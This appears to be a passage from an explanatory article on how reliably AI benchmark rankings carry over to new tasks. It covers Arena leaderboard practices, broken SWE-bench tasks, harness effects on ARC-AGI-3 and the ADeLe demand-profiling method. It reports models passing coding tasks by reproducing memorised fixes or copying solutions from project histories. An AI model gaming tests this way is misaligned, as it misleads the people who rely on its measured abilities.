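The tests were also very short. With 11 scenarios, each success is worth about nine points. The public leader on execution fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, which matches a drop from eight successes to five, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%, or from five to seven. Luck on short tests lowers a correlation even if the systems' abilities stay the same. A standard approximation is

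$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems. If luck accounts for half the variation on each test, two rankings will correlate at only about 0.5 even when the true order is identical on both. Real differences between the entries were probably small, since every team used the same model and could edit only part of the code. On the planning track, an entry with only cosmetic changes to the organisers' starter code reached the top public score of 72.73%, as did one with a prompt about twelve times as long.

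The official ranking was sensitive to scoring choices even without new tasks. It combined the public score, the hidden score and a measure of semantic match, weighted 60%, 30% and 10%. The first two ran from 0 to 100 and the third from 0 to 1, so the third had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have changed the winner, and so would giving the two tracks equal weight. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and track weight, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

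### How far benchmarks agree with each other

Public leaderboards usually compare more varied systems on longer tests, so their rankings should be more stable. To check whether they carry over to other tasks, an evaluator can compare the same systems' rankings on two benchmarks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues report that Exgentic, a study of general-purpose agents by Bandel and colleagues (2026), found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. Converted as before, these correlations mean that the two least similar benchmarks agree on the order of about 61% of pairs of systems, and the two most similar on about 83%.

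Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports better agreement. It compared rankings on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and close to that, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, although Epoch swaps these two figures in one passage of its write-up. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, relies on this agreement.

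Epoch AI also warns that such correlations tend to be higher when the models' release dates are far apart. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer one higher. Suppose four old models and four new ones take two benchmarks, and every new model beats every old one on both. Even if the two benchmarks rank the models within each group in unrelated orders, the rank correlation across all eight will average 0.76.

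Even with a median correlation of 0.73, benchmark rankings could match across generations of models but differ for competing models released around the same time, which are the ones buyers mostly choose between. Some of Epoch's correlations are also based on as few as five models, so individual values could easily be far off.

Rankings also seem to hold better between similar tasks. *AgentVQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark for AI agents that work from images. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, a general test that includes images, at 0.59 with the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and at only 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, a test on charts. Qwen3.8 27B ranked first on GPQA-Diamond but sixth on MMMU-Pro. However, AgentVQA's spatial planning questions ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as the physical track of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark that tests a similar skill,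 with a correlation of 0.895.

This is what one would expect if rankings carry over between tasks that need the same abilities. But with only twelve models, the 95% interval around 0.895 is wide, from about 0.66 to 0.97, so the advantage over MMMU-Pro could be much smaller than it looks.

### When scores fall and the order survives

The best-known evidence in favour of rankings comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. Many suspected that the classifiers had become good at those particular images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took 10,000 photographs of a similar age from Flickr, the same website used for the original, and had online workers check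 the labels under the original instructions.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. The best classifier on the old images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the order of the more than sixty models hardly changed. The old leader fell to third place and the fourth-place model rose to first, though both scored 72.2% after rounding. The lower-ranked models in the paper's main comparison moved by at most one place.

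The new scores were also easy to forecast from the old ones, using a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

For a classifier called ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old images, the fitted line predicts 66.7% on the new images, and the measured score was 67.0%. Each extra point on the old images corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new ones. This is evidence against the suspicion about tuning, because gains that came mainly from adapting to the old test should have shrunk on the new one.

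Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Average accuracy was about 2 points above the original level on another set they built from the photographs that the most workers had matched to the label. Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets, although all the images came from the same pool and had correct labels.

They also offer a simple model of how scores can drop without changing the order. Like the basic mixed model described earlier, it gives each classifier $j$ a single skill level $s_j$ and assumes that difficulty follows a normal distribution, here with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average accuracy over the images is then

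$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Take two classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5, and a test with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. They score 76% and 64%. On a harder test with $\mu = 1$, they score 50% and 36%. Both have lost more than 25 points, but a higher skill always gives a higher accuracy, so no change in difficulty can reverse them.

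Recht and colleagues do not claim that this explanation is true, but it identifies an assumption that users of any ranking can question. The ranking holds if one skill decides the results on both the old and new tasks. If the tasks draw on two skills, and the new tasks need more of the second, a system that is strong in the first can lose its lead. ImageNet was a favourable case because the new test had the same format, source and labels as the old one.

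More recent work on AI agents has also found that ranks are easier to forecast than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) forecasts results on eight agent benchmarks from a selection of their tasks. In five kinds of test, the rank correlation between forecast and actual results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The score forecasts were much less stable. The share of variation they explained ($R^2$) dropped from 0.90 to 0.54 in a test with random splits, and to 0.65 when the harness changed. The paper concludes that a ranking of agents is easier to defend than an estimate of their absolute capabilities.

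*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a small sample of tasks can closely reproduce the ranking from a full set. Rankings based on 15 randomly chosen tasks per benchmark correlated at 0.932 with those from the full data, at an estimated 82% lower cost, and 30 tasks raised the correlation to 0.976. Some of this agreement is automatic because the full data includes the sampled tasks. The paper does not claim that the full ranking is valid. Evaluators can use the method to get a similar leaderboard for less money, but they need other evidence to trust that leaderboard on new kinds of work.

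### A proposal to rank by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues want leaderboards to report how well their rankings predict later ones. They define predictive validity as the correlation between systems' ranks on the leaderboard's tasks and their ranks on other tasks. They propose three ways to measure it on AssetOpsBench, the industrial benchmark used in the competition.

The mildest test of whether a leaderboard ranking holds on new tasks uses held-out scenarios. The evaluator splits the benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of task types in both parts, and compares how the systems rank on each. Because the two parts are so similar, matching rankings are only weak evidence that the order will hold on new tasks, but a mismatch would be a serious problem for the leaderboard.

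Cross-subset transfer is a more demanding test. AssetOpsBench has six subsets, including one on chillers and one on hydraulic pumps. The evaluator ranks the agents on five subsets and tests whether the ranking holds on the sixth. Performance could plausibly vary widely between machines. The position paper cites PHMForge, a related benchmark, where the pass rate was 84.1% on bearings and 42.7% on motors.

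In the last test, the evaluator rewords the tasks without changing what the agent has to do. The evaluator might paraphrase a request, rename "Chiller 6" as "Unit-CHX-06", describe a time window differently or add irrelevant background. An agent that can really do the task should perform about as well on the new version.

To turn this into a leaderboard, the proposal gives each configuration $c$ (a model together with its setup) a composite score:

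$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar Y_c - \beta\,\sigma_{Y_c,\text{OOD}} - \gamma\,\text{IQR}(Y_c)$$

Here $\bar Y_c$ is the configuration's average score on the leaderboard tasks, and $\sigma_{Y_c,\text{OOD}}$ measures how much its rank varies across the three tests. $\text{IQR}(Y_c)$ is the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of its scores on single scenarios. A configuration therefore loses points for inconsistent results. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are meant to be fitted to data, but the researchers have not done this yet, and they leave even the form of the equation open.

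A fitted version of the equation would have to solve three problems. First, the equation subtracts a spread in rank positions from an average score, which is in different units. Unless someone rescales the terms or the fitting happens to correct for this, one term could outweigh the others so much that they hardly count, as happened to the semantic match score in the competition's ranking. Second, the interquartile range can mislead if scenarios have only pass or fail results. An agent that passes 60% of them has a range of 1, but agents that pass 80% and 10% both have a range of 0, so the worst agent avoids the penalty. Third, the plan is to choose weights that best match the rankings on the subset and rewording tests, but the score already uses the results of those tests, so a fair check would need a further set of tasks.

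Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues commit to publishing their position as refuted if a controlled experiment does not bear out these conditions:

- The rank correlation between leaderboard tasks and new tasks is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
- In at least 10% of the splits, one or more of the top three configurations fall out of the top five on the held-out tasks.
- Configurations with higher averages also tend to vary more on new tasks, with a correlation above 0.2.
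- The top ten by the new score differ enough from the top ten by average score that their overlap is below 0.85. The overlap is the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on either list.

Setting the thresholds in advance was good practice, but some are easy to meet. If two top-ten lists share nine configurations, the overlap is 9 out of 11 distinct configurations, or 0.82, so changing a single name is enough to satisfy the last condition. A noisy benchmark can also fall below 0.85 on the first condition even if the true order carries over perfectly. Comparing the correlation for held-out scenarios with the correlation for a new subset would be more informative. Noise affects both, so a large difference would suggest that the change of task caused it.

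The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for their position is still thin. Their position paper contains no new experiments and draws on fourteen unpublished studies of one industrial benchmark. It also cites the ImageNet study as showing that ranks fall under a modest shift, but that study reported that accuracy fell and ranks mostly stayed the same. None of the three proposed tests uses outcomes from a real workplace, such as how often operators overrule the agent. The researchers plan to weaken their central claim if a pilot study finds correlations above 0.95 for all three agent designs it covers.

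### Publishing only the best result

Rankings can also fail for reasons unrelated to how similar the new tasks are, such as developers choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and release only the best score. The paper counts 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

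"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test in which two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B were entered on Chatbot Arena without telling the organisers. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Each rating had a 95% interval of roughly 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is not unusual. A developer who entered 27 identical copies could expect the highest-rated one to score about 22 points above its true rating.

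Real versions of a model differ in quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. They received ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. If the higher-rated version is better, it makes sense to release it, but its published rating will still tend to be too high because the version that scores highest has probably also been lucky.

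According to Singh and colleagues, nothing guaranteed that the model available to the public was the same as the one on the leaderboard, so customers may not get the best private version.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to new tasks. Developers whose models appear in many Arena contests collect many users' prompts and can train on them. The researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark whose results closely track the Arena's. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. A model trained this way could climb the leaderboard without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the Arena and a stake in their rankings. They disclose this, and it is a weak reason to doubt the experiment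 with identical copies.

### Leaked and faulty items

A ranking also depends on whether the test items measure what they should. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An AI system solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier version, and stopped using it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tasks and contamination. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

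The two faults combined in one problem, whose hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, where the parameter appears. That kind of knowledge wouldn't help a programmer with a private codebase.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them to be broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, others accepted incomplete ones, and some task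 descriptions omitted requirements or were misleading.

OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, so an outside check is useful. A user who had audited the whole set estimated in a LessWrong comment, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

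A broken task, such as one whose test rejects correct solutions, changes the order of systems only if some pass it and others fail. A system may pass because it has memorized the original fix, guesses the expected name or finds the answer in the project's history. The top pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, the leading system passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. That is enough to decide the order of two systems a few points apart. OpenAI's audit does not report the ranking without the broken tasks. Even a pass on a sound task doesn't mean that a human reviewer would accept the code.

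### The same model in another harness

A leaderboard may also test a system in a different harness from the one its users will have. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

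The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. In it, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

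OpenAI had noticed a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A rival that scored 25% on those games would rank above Sol with the official harness but below it with OpenAI's changes.

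Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so it is still far ahead, but the mixed comparison overstates its lead by about 37 points.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the settings in its own products, which makes its models look better but also matches the way many customers run them. The adapter result is more relevant to a company that will use Astra through those products, while the Standard harness result is more useful to a company that plans to run models from several developers behind its own simple interface.

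## Explaining success and failure by task demands and model abilities

A ranking is more likely to hold on new tasks if those tasks require the same abilities as the old ones. To check whether they do, an evaluator has to describe what each task requires and what each system can do. Zhou and colleagues developed a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which they released in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026.

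### What an explanation requires

Suppose a model misreads a clause in a long lease, and someone says it failed because it knows too little property law. This explains the failure only if several things are true.

People must be able to judge how much legal knowledge a task needs without looking at how models did on it. If calling a task "hard" only means that models often fail it, its difficulty can't explain why they fail. Item response theory and similar methods infer difficulty from models' results, so their estimates can change when researchers add new models. Zhou and colleagues mention two studies of the abilities behind models' scores, done only months apart. One found three underlying factors and the other found one, most likely because the studies covered different models.

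The scale should also mean the same thing in every benchmark. Many benchmarks label their problems easy, medium or hard, but a hard problem in one may be easier than a medium problem in another.

Accuracy depends on how many hard items a test includes, as the earlier example of easy and hard tasks showed, but an estimate of ability shouldn't.

People also need to be able to tell the dimensions apart. If nobody can think of a task that needs a lot of legal knowledge but little logical reasoning, there is no point in saying that a model lacks one and has the other.

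Lastly, changing the supposed cause should change the result. An evaluator could paste the relevant law into the prompt without changing the lease or the question. If the model now reads the clause correctly in most attempts, missing knowledge was probably the problem. The pasted text also makes the prompt longer, so the evaluator should compare the results with those from pasting in an irrelevant law of the same length.

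### Eighteen demands on one question

ADeLe rates each item on 18 demands, each on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven concern cognitive abilities and five concern kinds of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, make an item harder without requiring more ability. The table gives the levels for three items from the study: a medical question about a 58-year-old man, a question about a Baron Todd, and an easy question about a population.

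| Demand | What the solver must do or know | Medical | Baron Todd | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Find specific details in the material | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understand the text | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Verbal expression | Put ideas into words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Form new concepts and generalise from examples | 0 | 1 | 0 |
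| Identifying relevant information | Recognise what helps with the task | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking | Monitor and direct one's own thinking | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Know the limits of one's knowledge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Work out what others believe, want or feel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Apply rules to premises | 3 | 2 | 1 |
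| Quantitative reasoning | Work with numbers | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Understand where objects are and how they interact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Medicine, law, engineering and so on | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology | 4 | 0 | 0 |
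| Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, art | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | Handle a kind of item that rarely appears elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Volume | Spend time reading and completing the task | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The medical question mainly requires medical knowledge, which counts as an applied science. It also requires a good deal of natural science, some logic and careful reading. If a model gets it wrong, the profile suggests that a gap in medical knowledge is the most likely cause, but it doesn't rule out the others.

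Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that must all be right. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each addition right, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, even though the exercise requires no more arithmetic skill than a single addition. Atypicality is meant to account for contamination, which is more likely when an item is common on the internet or in textbooks.

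Another measure, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the item wrong when guessing or following obvious cues. It is 75 for a question with four options and close to 100 for a good open question.

Levels 1 to 5 on the knowledge scales correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The researchers used education statistics to estimate that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ could solve a question at level $l$, and they applied this as a rule of thumb to the other scales. About one person in 100 should therefore be able to solve a level 3 question, whether it tests chemistry or logic, and about one in 10,000 a level 5 question.

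This rule makes the scales comparable, but it is a weak point because nobody checked it by giving the items to thousands of people. Whether level 4 in logic is as demanding as level 4 in chemistry depends on how well the rubrics (the written descriptions of each level) follow the rule. Zhou and colleagues also want ratios to be meaningful, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. By their own rule of thumb, level 4 corresponds to one person in 1,000 and level 2 to one in 10, and it is hard to see how that is a doubling.

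### Agreement on the levels

GPT-4o assigned the levels. For each item and scale, the researchers gave it the rubric, with three example items per level, and told it to reason step by step before choosing a level. This produced 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so producing all the ratings by hand would have taken roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

To see whether people understand the scales in the same way, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items for each demand, or 900 in total, with three raters per item. They measured agreement with an index called $r_{WG}$:

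$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma_E^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of an item's ratings, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance expected if the raters picked levels at random, about 2.9 for six levels. The index averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 for social sciences to 0.91 for scales such as attention. An average of 0.83 implies a variance of about 0.5, so the three ratings usually differed by about a level or less.

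The raters then met and settled their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for applied sciences. The main text of the March 2025 version calls these figures rank correlations, but its methods section and the supplement to the *Nature* version give them as $r_{WG}$.

These results are good, but the raters helped write the paper and knew the scales well, so outsiders with only the rubrics might agree less. Agreeing that an item has no demand of some kind also counts as full agreement in the index, and most of the items need no social understanding or spatial reasoning. High agreement on those two scales is therefore weaker evidence that people can tell level 3 from level 4.

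The method doesn't depend on a particular rater. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human consensus was 0.83, almost as high as GPT-4o's, while Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.74.

GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so a gap in its knowledge could distort both its ratings and its answers. The researchers checked whether it failed more often on items where its rating differed from the human one. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, and they conclude that there is little or no association. But positive and negative values cancel out in that average, and the individual correlations range from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 items per scale, a correlation beyond about ±0.28 is statistically significant. Five scales exceed that threshold, compared with about one expected by chance. GPT-4o's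 ratings of medical and legal items may be less reliable than the average suggests.

### From answers to abilities

The ADeLe battery contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75%, and took up to 500 items from each task. They started with 21,996 items and removed those that GPT-4o rated as very likely to be ambiguous, a matter of opinion or marked with a wrong answer key. They also dropped about 12% of the remaining items because two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. The choice of items therefore depends partly on how models performed, although the demand levels don't.

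Ideally, a test of one ability would use only items that require nothing else. Hardly any such items exist, so the researchers use items on which no other demand has a higher level than the one being measured. All three items in the table have level 2 for identifying relevant information, but only the population question counts toward that ability, because the other two have higher levels for other demands. The medical question counts only toward applied sciences. The Baron Todd question has its highest level, 3, for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, so it counts toward all three, and a wrong answer lowers a model's measured ability on each.

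The next step is to work out the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a(x-b)}}$$

$P(x)$ is the chance of success at demand level $x$, $b$ is the level at which this chance is 50%, and $a$ is the steepness of the curve. The model's ability is the area under the curve from zero upwards:

$$\int_0^\infty P(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{a}\ln\left(1 + e^{ab}\right)$$

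For a steep curve that starts near 100%, the area is almost the same as the 50% point. With $a = 1$ and $b = 4.3$, the area is 4.31. A model with an ability of 4.3 should therefore solve about half of the items at that level, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones. The area and the 50% point differ more for flatter curves. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 4$, the curve starts at only 77% and the area is 4.9.

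In the March 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues give an example of how ability differs from accuracy. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of the roughly 3,800 items on which natural science is the dominant demand, and its fitted ability is 4.3. Repeating the 699 level-5 items 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

The example is a calculation, not an experiment. The enlarged test would have about 350,000 level 5 items and only about 3,100 others, so its average would almost equal the success rate at level 5. Repeating the same items doesn't change that rate. The curve depends on the success rate at each level and gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 items. Ability is therefore unaffected by the number of items at each level, which is an improvement on accuracy.

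A model's score at a given level can still change if the tester adds a different kind of item at that level. Suppose a model solves 80% of the items that need level 3 chemistry and little else, but only 50% of those that also need level 3 logic. Both kinds count toward its natural science score. The model would score 65% at that level on a battery with equal numbers of each, but 50% on a battery with only the second kind, where it would appear to know less chemistry. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their selection rule makes the results depend on how demands are correlated in the battery.

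The curve fit also relies on an assumption that matters for the strongest models. The researchers add an imaginary data point at level 20 with a success rate of zero, and give it half of the total weight. They consider this plausible because, by their rule of thumb, only one person in $10^{19}$ could solve an item at level 20, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. But a machine may be able to do a task that no person can, just as a pocket calculator can do sums that no person could do unaided.

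The imaginary point has little effect on a steep curve, which would be near zero at level 20 anyway, but it has more effect on a flat one. Suppose a model solves 80% of the items at level 1 and 70% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points falls to 50% at level 11.3 and 24% at level 20. Adding the imaginary point would pull that curve down and give a much lower ability. Some of the models in the study have abilities above 5, where the battery has no separate levels, so those figures are extrapolations and partly reflect the imaginary point.

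### What the benchmarks demanded

The same ratings can show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues check whether a benchmark is sensitive and specific. A sensitive benchmark has items that cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and a specific one has items that demand little of anything else.

Many of the 20 benchmarks either cover too narrow a range of levels or make demands other than the one they are meant to test. One set of civil service examination questions, which its creators present as a test of logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on almost everything except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model that reasons well may therefore get a low score because it reads badly. The reasoning part of LiveBench, a benchmark that its creators update with new questions, has the same problem, although the battery includes only 56 of its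 items. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, covers a wide range of levels but mixes many demands, so its average score is hard to interpret.

Other benchmarks cover too narrow a range of demands. Five of them, including TimeQA and a test of date arithmetic, make uniformly low demands and may be too easy to distinguish between good models. The researchers also say that TimeQA and two similar benchmarks are insensitive to the difficulty of temporal reasoning, the skill they are meant to test. This criticism is weaker than the others because none of ADeLe's 18 scales measures temporal reasoning, so items could become harder in that respect without their ADeLe scores changing.

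No written test can perfectly isolate one skill, since every question has to be read. This matters most when someone uses a benchmark's average as a score for a single skill. An evaluator who has ratings of each item's demands can avoid this by picking items from several benchmarks that differ in how much logic they require, for example, but are easy in other respects. A company could also rate a sample of its own tasks and look for benchmark items with similar demands.

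Zhou and colleagues also argue that benchmarks are harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the abilities they target. They point out that a predictor given only atypicality, volume and unguessability separates successes from failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.84 for a predictor given all the scales. This result is harder to interpret because, according to the supplement, a predictor without those three measures still reaches 0.83. Long and unusual items also tend to be demanding in other ways, so volume may partly be a proxy for real difficulty.

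### What the models' profiles showed

The study tested 15 language models. Six came from OpenAI, from the old Babbage-002 to o1, and five from Meta's Llama family. The other four were versions of the Chinese model Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger model R1, a process called distillation.

Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Large models scored high on the knowledge scales, and small and distilled models scored much lower. This may be because a small model can learn a way of reasoning from a larger one but has less room to store facts.

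The reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought as R1 does, were better at logic and quantities. They were also better at identifying relevant information and at social cognition, and among the distilled models the benefit extended down to the one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The researchers suggest that a chain of thought may help a model separate the facts of a situation from what the people in it believe, but they advise caution because this result rests on only around 300 items.

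These gains may come from the reasoning models' training, their higher output limit or both. The researchers told the ordinary models to reason step by step too, but limited them to 2,000 tokens of output, while the reasoning models could use 16,384. The study also didn't test any ordinary Qwen models, so it can't show what distillation added. Testing each Qwen model before and after distillation, with the same output limit, would have better isolated its effect.

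Zhou and colleagues found that ability gains slowed between the second-largest and largest models in both the Llama and Qwen families. The Llama comparison is less clear because the two largest models belong to different releases and the last increase in size was smaller than the one before it (about 4.5-fold, against eightfold). In the fairer Qwen comparison, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised overall accuracy by 14 points, while going from 14 to 32 billion, a slightly larger proportional increase, raised it by 5. The researchers report the same slowdown in nearly all the ability estimates, which, unlike accuracy, have no upper limit that would eventually make gains shrink.

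The newest models in the study date from December 2024 and January 2025, and one of them, o1, already solved 84% of the battery. Later models have probably moved much closer to 100%, which would make their abilities hard to measure with these items. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the battery has very few good items at level 5 or above. They propose a second set of rubrics that would divide everything now rated "5 or more" into levels from 5 to 10 and leave the existing levels unchanged.

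### How far the explanation is causal

The March 2025 version says that the method allows "causal" explanation. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail, and explain that its second ability is two levels below the corresponding demand. They add that one could ask what would happen if that ability were higher or that demand lower.

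This explanation relies on an assumption about how abilities combine. If success depends entirely on the weakest match between ability and demand, a standard logistic function of that gap gives the system a 12% chance of success. The chance is higher if strengths elsewhere can partly make up for a weakness. The supplement tests different kinds of average for combining the matches, and the one that best separated successes from failures allows some compensation. Applied to these four demands, and ignoring guessing, it gives the system a 57% chance.

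A larger problem is that the data are observational. The researchers ran models on existing benchmark items, and items that are demanding in one way are often demanding in others. Conceptualisation correlates above 0.8 with two other demands, and is closely linked to logical reasoning and to the scales for monitoring one's own thinking. If a model fails on items that score high on all of these demands, we can't tell from its results which ability it lacks.

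Zhou and colleagues reply that two demands are distinct if someone could write an item that is high on one and zero on the other, and that such items are possible even at a correlation of 0.8. They also say that the correlations reflect the benchmarks they chose. Both points are fair defences of the scales, but an evaluator can estimate separate effects only if the benchmarks contain a good number of these unusual items. Zhou and colleagues call for more items that load on only a few demands.

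A model's ability profile can be misleading, as the spatio-physical reasoning scale shows. Among items on which a given demand was dominant, success fell as the demand rose for every one of the 18 scales except this one. The model still receives an ability score for it, because the fitting method always produces a falling logistic curve. Zhou and colleagues attribute the exception to the small number of spatial items in current benchmarks and want to keep the scale for future use. Until there are better items, claims about models' spatial ability from this battery deserve little weight, including the suggestion that distillation into small models harms it.

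Some evidence suggests that the profiles capture more than general difficulty. A predictor based on GPT-4o's rating of each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the full set of demands. This supports using several scales, but a demand can help predict failure without causing it.

Rewriting items would be a better test. A researcher could take a natural science question at level 5 that Llama-3.1-405B usually gets wrong and supply enough of the facts to lower the demand to level 3. The model's ability is 4.3, so its success rate should rise from below half to well above half, provided no other demand prevents it from succeeding. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length should not help. If both changes had the same effect, or neither had any, the explanation would be wrong. The supplement mentions other researchers who have rewritten problems by paraphrasing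 them or adding context and answer choices, so the technique is available. ADeLe could add a prediction, made beforehand, of how much each change should affect the success rate.

### From abilities to tendencies

A capable system can also fail because of its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. For example, an assistant that is able to assign staff to jobs well may still do it badly if it favours one gender. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of ADeLe, who admits to a likely bias in its favour, argues that extending the method to propensities could help check whether AI systems are safe to control.

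*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents such an extension. More ability should never hurt, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless system would try for the $500, and an overcautious one would take the $10.

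They therefore give each item a band of suitable propensities, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

$$P(\theta) = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

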